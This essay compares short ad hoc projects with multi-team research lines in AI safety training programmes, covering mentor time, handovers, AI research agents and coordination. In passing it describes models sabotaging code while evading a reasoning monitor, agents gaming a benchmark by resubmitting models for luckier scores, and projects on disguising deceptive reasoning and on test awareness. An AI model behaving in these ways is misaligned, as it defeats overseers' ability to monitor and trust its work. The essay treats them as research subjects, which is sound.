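# Ad hoc projects and structured research lines in AI safety research

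## What ad hoc projects and research lines are

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or behaviour their developers did not intend. It includes experiments on language models, mathematical work on what happens inside neural networks, and analysis of policy and security.

Newcomers do much of their AI safety research in ad hoc projects, which are short pieces of supervised work that end when their host programme ends. The alternative is a research line, a sequence of projects on one question in which each team starts from the previous team's results, code and open problems. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two, so the case for either has to rely on the programmes' own records, evidence from other sciences and, in places, calculations with invented numbers.

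Short projects are so common partly because the field grew so fast. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It also cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that recruit and train people for the field, that about 2,000 research fellows will go through training in 2026, compared with some 300 fellows in all other areas. That year's trainees would probably outnumber everyone working full time in the field in 2025. A doctorate, the usual way into research, takes far too long to absorb that growth.

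Most people enter the field through programmes that match a newcomer with an experienced researcher for about three months and expect written work at the end. AI companies run them too. OpenAI's fellowship lasts from September 2026 to February 2027, and each fellow is expected to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Anthropic's lasts four months, and the company says more than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers or other public technical work, as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026). The short format suits mentors, who are scarce and mostly have other jobs, and trainees, who can find out whether they like research before they give up a career for it.

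Programmes call newcomers fellows, scholars or mentees; "trainee" covers all of these. A project usually begins with the mentor. At SPAR, a part-time remote programme, the mentor must propose a project that fits into three months and explain how it would reduce catastrophic risk. Trainees then apply, and the mentor picks among them. Some scoping happens after selection. In the stream that Anthropic researchers run at MATS, the best-known full-time programme, mentors pitch projects at an opening session and fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

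From then on the trainee does nearly all the reading, coding, experiments and drafting. The mentor typically meets the trainee for thirty minutes to an hour each week, answers questions on Slack and comments on drafts. One biosecurity mentor at MATS warns applicants, "I will not debug code." Research managers on the programme staff also check in, help with stalled projects and track deadlines. MATS fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium in the last weeks. The paper often comes later, and fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently need further funding and mentorship after the programme to finish theirs.

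### Four tests

An ad hoc project is a piece of research that one team carries out in a single period, with no planned predecessor or successor. The term is not a criticism, since a single well-chosen experiment may need no follow-up. "Research line" has no settled meaning in AI safety, where people use "agenda", "direction" and "stream" for several different things, so it is safer to identify a research line by set criteria than by what people call it.

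- Shared question. Can someone write down one question that every project in the sequence helps to answer? "Interpretability" fails, because it is a subject. "Does a model's written reasoning show when the model is sabotaging its task?" passes.
- Shared methods and tools. Do the teams use the same code, data and measures, so that a number from a later project can stand beside a number from an earlier one?
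- Handover. Does each team receive the code, data, failed attempts and open questions of the team before it, and start from them? A public repository that nobody opens does not count.
- Stopping condition. Has anyone written down in advance which findings would end the work?

A sequence needs the question, the tools and the handover to be a research line. The stopping condition is more a sign of a well-run one. Without it, a line continues until the money or the people run out, whereas an ad hoc project stops on a set date whatever the results. Of the four, handover is the best evidence of a research line, because teams can share a question and tools by accident. For example, two teams that have never spoken may download the same public dataset.

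Suppose a team spends three months building fifty coding tasks in which a model has a chance to sabotage the code, and measures how often a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches the sabotage. A second team inherits the tasks, the monitor and a note that eight of the tasks reveal the answer. It drops those eight, trains a model to keep its reasoning bland, and reports how far detection falls on the remaining forty-two. A third team then studies the cases the monitor missed. All three teams had agreed at the outset to stop if a small amount of training could push detection below a set level, because nobody should then rely on such a monitor. This work meets every test for a research line. In the ad hoc version, each team writes its own tasks and builds its own monitor, so nobody can compare the results of their three papers.

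### What a research line is easily confused with

A research agenda is a written statement of the questions someone thinks worth answering, and why. Its author may never find anyone to carry it out. Projects are less closely tied to agendas than fellowship programmes' listings suggest. Garg reviewed the public project lists of four programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* and described fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". A reader can guess from such a project what the senior researcher believes in. But a research line requires further projects on the same question, and the reader can't tell from one project whether anyone will do them.

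A list of open problems needs even less structure than an agenda, because its items don't have to share a rationale. David Hilbert's 23 problems of 1900 are a famous example from mathematics. Two people can solve different problems on such a list with unrelated methods and without knowing of each other.

Themed streams are the hardest to tell apart from research lines, and they vary widely. At MATS, a stream consists of one or more mentors with a research agenda who guide fellows through related projects, but these projects can run in parallel without drawing on one another. The Anthropic stream ranges from model internals to security and model welfare. Its mentors share infrastructure, which partly counts as shared tools, but no single question connects their work. The stream of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit, is close to a research line that trainees join temporarily.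 It pursues one mathematical approach to explaining how neural networks behave. Mentors and fellows choose projects with ARC's research goals in mind, and most fellows work on several. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

A research organisation is an employer that can run several research lines or none. A line can continue after the organisation where it began has closed if someone takes the code and notes with them.

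Philosophy of science has an older, similar-sounding notion. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that the proper unit for judging science is a series of theories, which he called a research programme (unrelated to the training programmes above). The series has a "hard core" that its adherents agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. Newtonian physics is the standard illustration. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws of motion and gravitation and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. For Lakatos, a research programme is progressive while its changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when the changes only account for failed predictions after the fact.

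The practical notion of a research line leaves out Lakatos's hard core. Members of the invented monitoring line could disagree completely about whether written reasoning is a trustworthy guide to what a model is doing, and a result either way would be progress. The practical notion also leaves out the demand for novel predictions, which would make little sense for a team that builds a dataset. Lakatos had no interest in who maintains the code. He also gave no rule for quitting, because he thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme if one was honest about the odds. The stopping condition is therefore stricter than anything he required. His distinction between changes that open up new findings and changes that rescue old ones is still useful when assessing the fourth or fifth project on a question.

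### Some hard cases

The following cases are hypothetical, though people who have spent time around these programmes will probably recognise them.

For example, a mentor might supervise five projects on deception in language models, each with its own dataset and its own definition of deception. These projects are ad hoc because they share a topic but not a question, and nothing passes from one to the next except what the mentor remembers. If the mentor writes down what they learned, such as which ideas fail quickly, and a sixth trainee starts from it, a research line may begin.

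A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that each new cohort reruns on the latest models is harder to classify. It easily meets the criteria for question, tools and handover, but if every cohort runs the same script and adds a column to the same table, no team's findings affect what the next team does. The work is useful, like keeping a weather record, but it barely counts as a research line. It becomes a proper one when a cohort notices something odd, such as a jump in scores that might come from newer models recognising the test, and the next cohort tests that explanation. A benchmark does have a natural stopping point, because little is left to measure once the leading models all score near the maximum.

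A weekend hackathon entry that turns into a paper half a year later is still one ad hoc project, because the same people have kept working on the same idea. It becomes part of a research line only when somebody starts another project from the problems the paper left open.

A one-off replication, in which a team repeats someone else's study to see whether the result holds, is organised ad hoc even though its content builds on earlier work. It may even use the original code, but the original team did not plan for it and nobody has planned what comes next. If the original team changes its methods in response, the two studies may prove to be the start of a line. The tests apply to sequences of studies, so a single paper is often not enough to tell whether the work is ad hoc or part of a line.

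### How five programmes set up projects

A programme's format does not determine whether a trainee does an ad hoc project or continues an existing research line. GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, lets research fellows spend three months on a project of their choice. Some of its winter 2026 fellows moved into entirely new areas, and others extended earlier work (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). Still, a programme's rules on who chooses the question and what happens afterwards make one form or the other much easier.

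MATS is full-time and mostly in person, in Berkeley and London. The autumn 2026 cohort runs for ten weeks, and the one starting in January 2027 is set to run for twelve. Each fellow has their own project, with collaboration in some streams. Streams differ in who picks the question. The mentors of one on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction, while a biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own projects. The funded extension of six to twelve months matters most here, because it gives a fellow roughly nine to fifteen months in total, enough for a second project that builds on the first. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows go on to the extension, and it accounts for around 60% of all fellows' time in the program. MATS has also added a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year, meant for researchers with long agendas of their own,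 according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory. The initial phase of the fellowship is ad hoc by default, but the extension makes a short research line possible, usually one that consists of a single person's work.

SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from February to May with more than 130 projects, which SPAR describes as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. Trainees worked 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. The mentor decides nearly everything, including the question, the size of the team and who is on it. The round ends with an online Demo Day, where teams present to AI safety organisations. Continuing after that is optional, though SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* notes that many pairs do. The project is normally ad hoc for the trainee but may well be one step in a research line for the mentor. SPAR advertises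 itself to mentors as a way to advance their own agendas, and it requires junior mentors to propose something adjacent to their existing research. Continuity then depends on the mentor. SPAR also requires trainees to write regular reports, which would serve quite well as handover notes if mentors gave them to the next team.

LASR Labs, in London, is the nearest of the five to a pure ad hoc format. Its winter 2027 round lasts thirteen weeks, full-time, in teams of three or four with a supervisor. In "week 0", participants learn about a few proposed projects, criticise them and state their preferences, and the staff then form the teams. They spend the remaining twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper. Participants can therefore influence which question they work on, but only from among the projects proposed for that round. Each project has a submission deadline, whereas a research line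 would have a stopping condition. Many alumni have continued working with their supervisors, so follow-up work does happen, but it depends on the people involved.

Most projects at AI Safety Camp are ad hoc, and where there is a research line, the project lead keeps it going. The camp is online and part-time and lasts three months. Its eleventh edition, from January to April 2026, had 27 public projects, to which team members gave ten hours a week. The lead proposes the research question and can be fairly junior, since a year of a doctorate or an earlier programme is enough. Organisers help the lead improve the plan, and the lead then selects the team and also works on the project for at least ten hours a week. Organisers tell applicants that the idea need not be original, so a lead can continue someone else's work. After the tenth edition, some teams had papers and some had grants for follow-up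 research. A few lines evidently do run through the camp. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations, Ellen mentions agendas that the camp has hosted repeatedly and argues that a longer financial runway would be especially valuable for them. The camp has to raise money for each edition, so it can hardly promise a lead a place in the next one.

Apart Research starts with the shortest kind of project, a hackathon of about 48 hours. Entrants bring their own ideas within the event's theme, and teams are small. The costs in *Running the Bogotá hub*, an account of one local site, imply about three participants per finished report. Apart invites roughly the top 5–20% of projects to its Studio, where teams first write up their work and then spend around five weeks developing a proposal. About 40% of Studio participants advance to a fellowship of 12 to 24 weeks that aims at a publication,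 according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, so roughly 2–8% of entries get that far. The totals to November 2025 are of the same order, with 485 hackathon reports and 22 peer-reviewed publications by fellows. Apart considers the early exits useful because they free up support for the most promising teams. This pipeline selects and lengthens ad hoc projects, whereas in Apart's partnered fellowships trainees spend about 16 weeks on an agenda that experts at a partner organisation have defined. If the partner keeps the code and sets the next team to work on what remains, those weeks belong to a research line.

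## How each form uses mentors' time

One argument for research lines is that they should let experienced mentors, who are in short supply, support more trainees in the same number of hours. Mentors spend much of their time on a project finding a question that a newcomer can answer in three months and explaining the background. On a research line, the next team inherits both, so the mentor does that work once.

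Each step of the argument could be wrong. Something other than a shortage of mentors may be holding the field back. Set-up may take less of a mentor's time than people assume, or the inherited code and notes may need so much upkeep that starting afresh would take less work. And a mentor who saves ten hours may not spend them on another trainee.

### Are mentors scarce?

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 people for MATS Research, including funders as well as hiring managers and research leads from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. He concluded that technical organisations struggle to grow because they have too few senior people who can supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, and an organisation that hires too fast can overwhelm its existing staff. Many employers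 therefore pass over promising juniors, even when they have the money to pay them, and hire people who can work almost unsupervised.

This finding rests on impressions rather than measurement. Teichman did all the interviews and analysis himself, MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and he gives no figure for how many juniors are too many. MATS also has a stake in the finding, since a shortage of people who can supervise is a good reason to fund it. Some larger organisations were exceptions, as they had senior people with time to spare but could not get approval for new posts. The interviews were also mostly about employees. Managing an employee is a heavier commitment than meeting a trainee once a week, though the same people often do both and have to fit them into the same working week.

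In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, writes that applications from mentors are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from fellows by 1.8, but what he calls deployed research talent by only 1.25. At those rates, the number of would-be mentors for each would-be fellow rises by about 22% a year. This is odd if mentors are the bottleneck, because it looks as if the shortage is easing.

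However, MATS turns most of those mentors down. It accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to figures Kidd gave in the discussion under his post. A shortage of good supervisors may explain some of the rejections, but MATS also rejects mentors for reasons other than their ability to supervise. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, MATS considered how far each mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, whether the mentor already had a good supply of students, and whether another mentor in the same style would unbalance the field.

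That winter MATS lacked the money to admit as many trainees as its chosen mentors wanted, so most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. Rocket and colleagues nonetheless repeat MATS's long-standing view that mentor time is its limiting constraint. Money and mentor time could each be the limit in different seasons, but when money is the limit, saving mentors' time does not let MATS admit more trainees. The gap between 1.8 and 1.25 doesn't establish that mentor time is the constraint either, because applicants can also fail to become researchers for lack of funding, jobs or ability. Kidd describes his post as a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than he would like.

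How many trainees a mentor can supervise also depends on how much help each one needs, and people close to MATS disagree about whether trainees now need more help or less. One commenter told Kidd that the typical participant had got worse over several cohorts, and that half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all gone up, but agreed that mentors now care more about running experiments than about strategy. If both are right, mentors spend less time fixing code than they used to but have to make more of the decisions about what to work on, and a research line would let them reuse those decisions.

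The shortage seems real, but it is a shortage of people with judgement that programmes and employers trust, not of people willing to hold a weekly meeting. Research lines may therefore have a benefit that counting hours misses. Once a senior researcher has chosen the question, the measures and the order of work, someone less experienced, such as a trainee from the second team, may be able to supervise the third or fourth project, with the senior mentor checking in once a month. That is conjecture, but the arrangement would make use of the many willing people whom MATS now rejects.

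### Where the hours go

There seems to be no published log of how mentors divide their time between scoping, explaining and supervising. The nearest figures come from Rocket and colleagues, who surveyed the 63 trainees of the winter 2023–24 cohort. By the trainees' estimates, the median mentor spent two hours a week communicating with each of them, and the average was three. Over the ten-week research phase, that makes 20 to 30 hours per trainee, not counting the mentor's work before the start, including choosing the question and reading applications.

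Reading applications took mentors a lot of time. MATS had 429 applicants that winter, and mentors screened them with demanding questions and tasks. The most selective accepted 2.6% of their applicants. MATS had bought a coding test to save mentors time, but it could only afford to test 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take it. One mentor scored every applicant on a spreadsheet and reported that this took a lot of time for little benefit. A research line saves mentors this work only if the same trainee stays on, because each new team member has to be as good as the last.

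Background explanations are easier to reuse, but a mentor can often reuse them without a research line. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), gave 30 people a month of remote training that winter, then chose ten for the research phase. He did research in front of them, lectured on core techniques and discussed open problems, then had them work in pairs on a two-week sprint. The pairs he accepted continued their own sprint projects. One course prepared all of them because the projects shared a subject.

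In a research line, a later project can also reuse more specific knowledge, such as why the last team chose one dataset over another, which measures turned out to be misleading and what the team tried that didn't work. This knowledge may account for less of a mentor's time than the argument assumes. The time saved also depends on who chooses the question. Most MATS mentors that winter "shaped" a project that the trainee helped to define, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. When the trainee does the scoping, a later project can save less of the mentor's time.

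### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the two hours of supervision a week, which is the median at MATS. Suppose an ad hoc project takes 44 hours of a mentor's time, with 20 for set-up and 24 for supervision, at two hours a week for twelve weeks. A research line takes 60 hours at the start, when the mentor decides on the research question, oversees the building of shared tasks and measures, and writes up the background. Each project after that takes 23 hours, with 5 for set-up and 18 for supervision, which is lighter because the trainee can look up the answers to basic questions.

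If the line ends after two projects, it has taken 106 hours of mentors' time, against 88 for two ad hoc projects. With a third project it takes less time, at 129 hours against 132. The break-even number of projects is the hours needed to start the line divided by the hours saved per project, which here is 60 divided by 21, or just under three.

Much of this depends on trainees on a line needing less supervision. If they need the full 24 hours, the saving per project drops from 21 hours to 15, and the two forms take the same total mentor time after four projects. There is some reason to expect this, since early teams tend to take the easy questions, and the fourth team must understand three earlier projects before it can do anything new.

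The example also leaves out upkeep. Somebody has to fix the shared code when companies withdraw the models an experiment ran on or software libraries change. The team also writes a handover at the end of each project, and the mentor should read it because the trainees may not realise which of their failed attempts matter. If the code takes four hours per project and the handover takes three, the mentor's time per project rises from 23 hours to 30.

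| Projects completed | Ad hoc (hours) | Research line (hours) | Research line with upkeep (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 83 | 90 |
| 2 | 88 | 106 | 120 |
| 3 | 132 | 129 | 150 |
| 4 | 176 | 152 | 180 |
| 5 | 220 | 175 | 210 |
| 6 | 264 | 198 | 240 |

With seven hours of upkeep, the line starts saving mentor time at the fifth project instead of the third. Upkeep also casts doubt on the claim about trainees. A mentor with 264 hours can supervise six ad hoc projects. On a line, the same mentor can supervise eight projects without upkeep, but only six with it.

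If the mentor leaves during an ad hoc project, only that project is lost. On a line, the mentor may also lose most of the 60 hours. Suppose the chance that the line ends is the same after every project. The average number of projects is then one divided by that chance, and the line saves time on average only if the chance is below 35%, or below about 23% once upkeep is included. A line that just breaks even at 23% has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching a fifth project. Most such lines would waste some of their mentor's time, and a few long ones would make up for it. A programme that backs a dozen lines can tolerate those odds more easily than a mentor who has only one. A successor who can pick up the code and notes improves the odds, so the three hours spent on each handover seem worthwhile.

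A mentor can start six ad hoc projects in the same week, but on a research line, a project that depends on the last team's results has to wait for them, so the line saves mentors' time over a year or more. Two or three teams can work on different parts of the question at the same time, but then they share less of the set-up. A programme that must place hundreds of people this summer gets little help from savings that begin next spring.

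Mentors may spend the saved time on their own projects instead of on trainees. Rocket and colleagues found that in the winter of 2023–24, 95% of mentors said one more trainee would slow their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from the trainees they already had. This conflict is somewhat weaker when a research line follows the mentor's own research, because the trainee's results are then partly the mentor's progress.

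### Research managers and peers

Programmes can save mentors time in ways that work under either form. The best-documented example is MATS's use of research managers, which grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with the mentor Ethan Perez. Each week, a staff member asked each of his trainees how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed and whether they had any feedback for him. The staff member then sent Perez a summary. Perez thought these notes gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins. MATS offered the service much more widely from that winter.

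At the end of the winter, Rocket and colleagues asked mentors how many productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks. The median was 4.0 hours and the average 8.9. The median mentor would have accepted a $3,000 grant in place of the service. Trainees reported a larger median gain of ten hours but valued the service at only $1,000, perhaps because many of them were students. These figures are guesses made afterwards in a survey run by the people who provided the service, and only about fifteen mentors seem to have answered. With roughly three trainees to a mentor, a gain of four hours is little more than an hour per trainee. That is much less than the 21 hours per project saved by the research line, but that example is invented, while the four hours were reported by actual mentors.

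Research managers gave trainees some support that mentors would probably not have provided themselves. Every mentor who answered thought they could have given some of the same help, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. In those cases, the manager's work benefited trainees but saved the mentor little time. A generalist's help also has limits. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that theirs could use more research experience. Comparable figures for recent cohorts are lacking, but the interviewees in Teichman's study reported growing demand for people who facilitate research and manage projects.

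A research manager could be more valuable on a structured research line than on a one-off project, because the manager may stay on when the trainees leave after three months. The manager's weekly summaries, like the reports that SPAR's trainees write, could also serve as handover notes if the trainees agreed.

Peers help too. Mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS for 38% of trainees that winter, and half of the rest chose their fellow trainees. One person whose mentor knew the project only in outline said that another trainee and the research manager had provided enough guidance. A colleague can find a bug, notice a gap in an argument or stop someone from wasting two weeks. Two newcomers are less likely to see that their question isn't worth answering, since neither has much experience. Previous members of a research line can give help somewhere between a peer's and a mentor's. They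 may be only months ahead, but they know things like why the team dropped a dataset, and can quickly answer questions that the mentor would have to look up.

### Two attempts to supervise on a larger scale

University computer scientists have tried to stretch supervision much further. *Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the most extreme attempt, in which 1,697 people from 62 countries signed up over two years for three projects led by four academics at Stanford, UC Santa Cruz and Cornell. The projects were open to anyone. Each week, the lead researcher set a goal that would take five to ten hours, such as interviewing users or proposing an experiment, and participants worked on it alone or in teams. They then commented and voted on one another's submissions. The lead and two part-time assistants read the highest-rated ones, discussed them with the participants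 in an hour-long video broadcast, and announced the next goal. When a task needed coordination, a participant with a good record took charge of it for the week.

The leads generally spent two hours a week on this, and more near deadlines. The median MATS mentor spent two hours a week on a single trainee. With that much of the lead's time, the project on human-computer interaction produced two full papers at leading conferences. Participants made 84% of the edits to one of the project's papers, compared with 85% by the lead's doctoral students on similar papers.

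The headcount makes the method look better than it is, though. Only 15% of the people who signed up for that project were still active after ten weeks. On one paper, 36 people earned authorship after about a year of work and another 41 were acknowledged. The leads could not see who had done what, so participants privately divided 100 points among their colleagues and an algorithm used the results to order the authors. Not knowing who did what would be a serious drawback in AI safety, where employers rely heavily on the word of someone who has worked closely with the candidate. Vaish and colleagues also warn against comparing their hours with those of an ordinary laboratory, because they wanted to give people access to research and chose projects that suited a crowd.

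Two of the projects are relevant to the choice between one-off work and a research line. The human-computer interaction group built an online marketplace for paid tasks. A second cohort joined the existing members after twelve weeks and a third some months later, and both worked on the same platform. Reviewers rejected the group's first full paper, mainly because it covered too many ideas, and the two successful papers came from splitting it up. A team that disbanded after three months would have had little chance to do that. The computer vision project got as far as a poster with 54 authors, but despite having so many participants, it stopped when its lead went on sabbatical. The two projects differed in many other ways, so they illustrate the risk in the worked example but can't be used to estimate its size.

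Agile Research Studios, developed at Northwestern University, are closer in scale to an AI safety programme. *Agile Research Studios* (Zhang, Easterday and colleagues, 2017) presents them as a way to train more undergraduates in research without more mentoring from faculty. Vaish and colleagues put the capacity at about twenty students per academic, and Agile Research University, which teaches the method to other universities, advertises more than twenty. Students plan their work as agile software teams do, using shared tools to plan, ask for help and reflect on progress. They learn from one another as well as from the professor. The method is meant to make them better at directing themselves, so that they need the professor less.

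If one supervisor can handle twenty students, the case for using research lines to save mentors' time is weaker. Students in a studio do independent research, so the time saved comes from shared routines for planning and getting help, which a mentor could also use for twenty unrelated projects. But most of the evidence comes from the people who invented the method. It also concerns students on a university campus, whereas an AI safety mentor with another job may see trainees only on a weekly call. A programme would have to build the routines itself, as MATS has partly done with its research managers.

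### What AI agents change

An AI agent that can run experiments could do some of the work that trainees now do, and perhaps some of the supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents at Anthropic on a task with a clear score in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents had to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user's mistaken belief or obeying a disguised harmful request. Public benchmarks already exist for all ten.

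For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about thirty minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agent posted the score and its code to a shared forum and began again. Each attempt started in a fresh session with a memory file of the agent's earlier attempts.

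The agents improved the benchmark scores on all ten problems, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, against 20% for the humans. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues don't dispute, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

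Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, so a mentor's suggestion for what to try first seems to add little on problems of this kind. But people had already done most of what a mentor does when scoping a project. They had chosen the ten problems, checked the benchmarks, ruled out methods that damage a model's general abilities and decided what counted as cheating. Later runs can reuse this set-up, so in this respect agents make a research line more attractive. Preparing the first run takes a lot of work. After that, each agent costs roughly $4 an hour in language model charges, or about $20 an hour for a team of five, not counting the hardware that trains the target models.

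The study also roughly tests whether passing on results helps. When the researchers removed the forum where the five agents read one another's results, the share of the gap the agents closed on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and agents that share results over two days are not much like teams that succeed each other over a year. Still, few other studies have removed a shared record and measured the difference. Sharing may also narrow the range of methods. On the problem of giving in to users, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, though the dominant literature probably explains much of that.

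*Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay from early 2025, anticipated some of this. It argues that research groups should split research into specialised, repeatable tasks, as factories did with craft work, and give each task to its own specialised agents, rather than wait for an artificial scientist that can take over a human's job. Every researcher would then manage a fleet, and it would not matter if most of the agents' attempts failed. Anthropic's set-up only partly matches this. It had separate agents for reading the literature and checking code, but each of the five researchers proposed, programmed and revised a method from start to finish. One commenter on the essay objected that talk of fleets assumes a particular design, and that safety researchers will probably end up with an untidy mix of scripts, tools and agents.

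The essay recommends keeping thorough, current documentation and putting code in one place, because AI tools work better with more context. A new trainee needs the same things, so a group that already keeps such records for its agents would need almost no extra work for the handovers in the worked example. But agents also make it easier to start from scratch. If they can build a new team's dataset and monitor in a couple of days, inheriting another team's is less useful, and the case for the research line then depends on what the earlier teams found out.

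Neither effect removes the need for someone experienced to check the work. The senior engineers in Teichman's interviews got more out of AI tools than juniors did because they noticed badly designed code and corrected it, while juniors often accepted it and left code that someone had to rewrite. A trainee with an agent may therefore produce several times as much for the mentor to review. Even on Anthropic's well-specified problems, monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Much of alignment research has no score at all, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks are too fuzzy to supervise well, so that agents could make systematic errors which neither they nor their human reviewers notice. Mentors can't rely on a benchmark to check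 such tasks, and on a research line they have to check the inherited results as well as the new ones.

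## How each form coordinates work across the field

Some people who ask for better coordination in AI safety want to stop teams from unknowingly duplicating work. Others want teams to share tools and data so that their results are comparable. Still others worry that too many researchers follow one approach while nobody works on promising alternatives. Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a popular benchmark makes results comparable but also attracts researchers to the questions it can measure.

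Within a research line, the handover between teams prevents most accidental duplication, and each team inherits the previous team's code and data. This does not help teams in other programmes that have never heard of the line. Two lines could duplicate each other for years, while two identical ad hoc projects waste about three months of one team's work.

A research line can also worsen how effort is spread across the field. Trainees who join it work on a question chosen a year or more earlier. If most lines start from the approach that looked best at the time, many people will still be working on that approach after its prospects have changed. Ad hoc projects let people switch approaches every few months, but they may all switch to the one in the latest exciting paper.

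### Overlap in SPAR's project list

SPAR (2026) published a list of 137 projects for its spring round, each with a short description by its mentors. The list is a rare record of what many mentors separately thought was worth doing at the same time, and several of the projects are closely related.

Two of the projects used steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change its behaviour. Shivam Raval of Harvard wanted to find vectors that control how a model writes out its reasoning, and to show how someone could make that reasoning look faithful when it is deceptive. Iván Arcuschin Moreno, an independent researcher, wanted to use steering vectors to make models write down more of the factors behind their answers. If Raval's team succeeded, Arcuschin Moreno's team could not assume that a model that seemed to disclose more was disclosing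 the truth. On a research line, one person would probably have planned the two projects together as attack and defence, with the same models and the same measure of faithfulness.

Georg Lange and Sriram Balasubramanian both proposed AI agents that analyse circuits, the groups of connected parts inside a neural network that together produce some behaviour. Lange wanted agents to describe what each circuit does, while Balasubramanian wanted them to spot unsafe behaviour as a model runs. The two projects could use much of the same software. Lange's project followed an earlier SPAR project in which his team had built agents to explain single features of a model, so he already had work to share.

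Three other projects dealt with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Qiyao Wei asked how to measure it and how to build models that deliberately show it. Damiano Fornasiere and Mirko Bronzi wanted to study its causes and ways to reduce it, and Santiago Aranguri wanted better tests for models that have it. Wei's models would have made good test cases for the other two projects, but because all three were in the same round, the models might not have been ready in time.

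A less obvious pair of proposals concerned reproducible inference, which means getting exactly the same output when a model runs twice on the same input. Roy Rinberg proposed to find out why outputs vary across machines and batch sizes. Yogev Bar On proposed to remove some of the variation by doing the main calculations with whole numbers. Bar On could have used Rinberg's results to learn how much of the problem his method would solve.

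Some of the overlap on SPAR's list was clearly planned, though a reader has to find these research lines among the individual entries. Maxime Riche and Daniel Tan helped mentor two projects on inoculation prompting, a training technique meant to stop a model that learns one bad habit from picking up others. One project looked for the technique's drawbacks and the other for ways to predict when it works. SaferAI, a non-profit, offered two projects on its model of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, one to refine the method and one to test whether language models could replace the human experts who supply its estimates. Besides Lange, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri also presented their benchmark as the continuation of a project they had run with other trainees.

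The list can't show how often projects overlap by accident, because the entries are brief, the mentors may have known about one another, and SPAR may have introduced those who didn't. Some duplication is also useful, since a result is more believable when two teams reach it independently. But the list was public before SPAR told applicants whether they were accepted. Someone could have spent an afternoon reading it and put each of these groups of mentors in touch before work began, without setting up a research line.

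### Why everyone may choose the same approach

Researchers can divide their effort badly even when they all know what the others are doing. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. The chemists "are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes, because only model building could have solved it.

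The chemists in the story have all judged the odds correctly. But each has asked which method is more likely to succeed, when the group needs to know how much one more person would add to each. The first chemist to work on toy models may add much more than the hundredth to work on X-rays, who adds very little.

Kitcher put this into a formula in which a method's chance of success with *n* people is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and *k* is how quickly its chance approaches *p* as people are added. Each new person adds less than the one before. If the better method has prospects *p*₁ and the worse one *p*₂, and the group has *N* people, the best number to put on the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*. Some people should work on the worse method whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*. This happens when the group is large,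 adding people raises the chances of success quickly, or the two methods have similar prospects.

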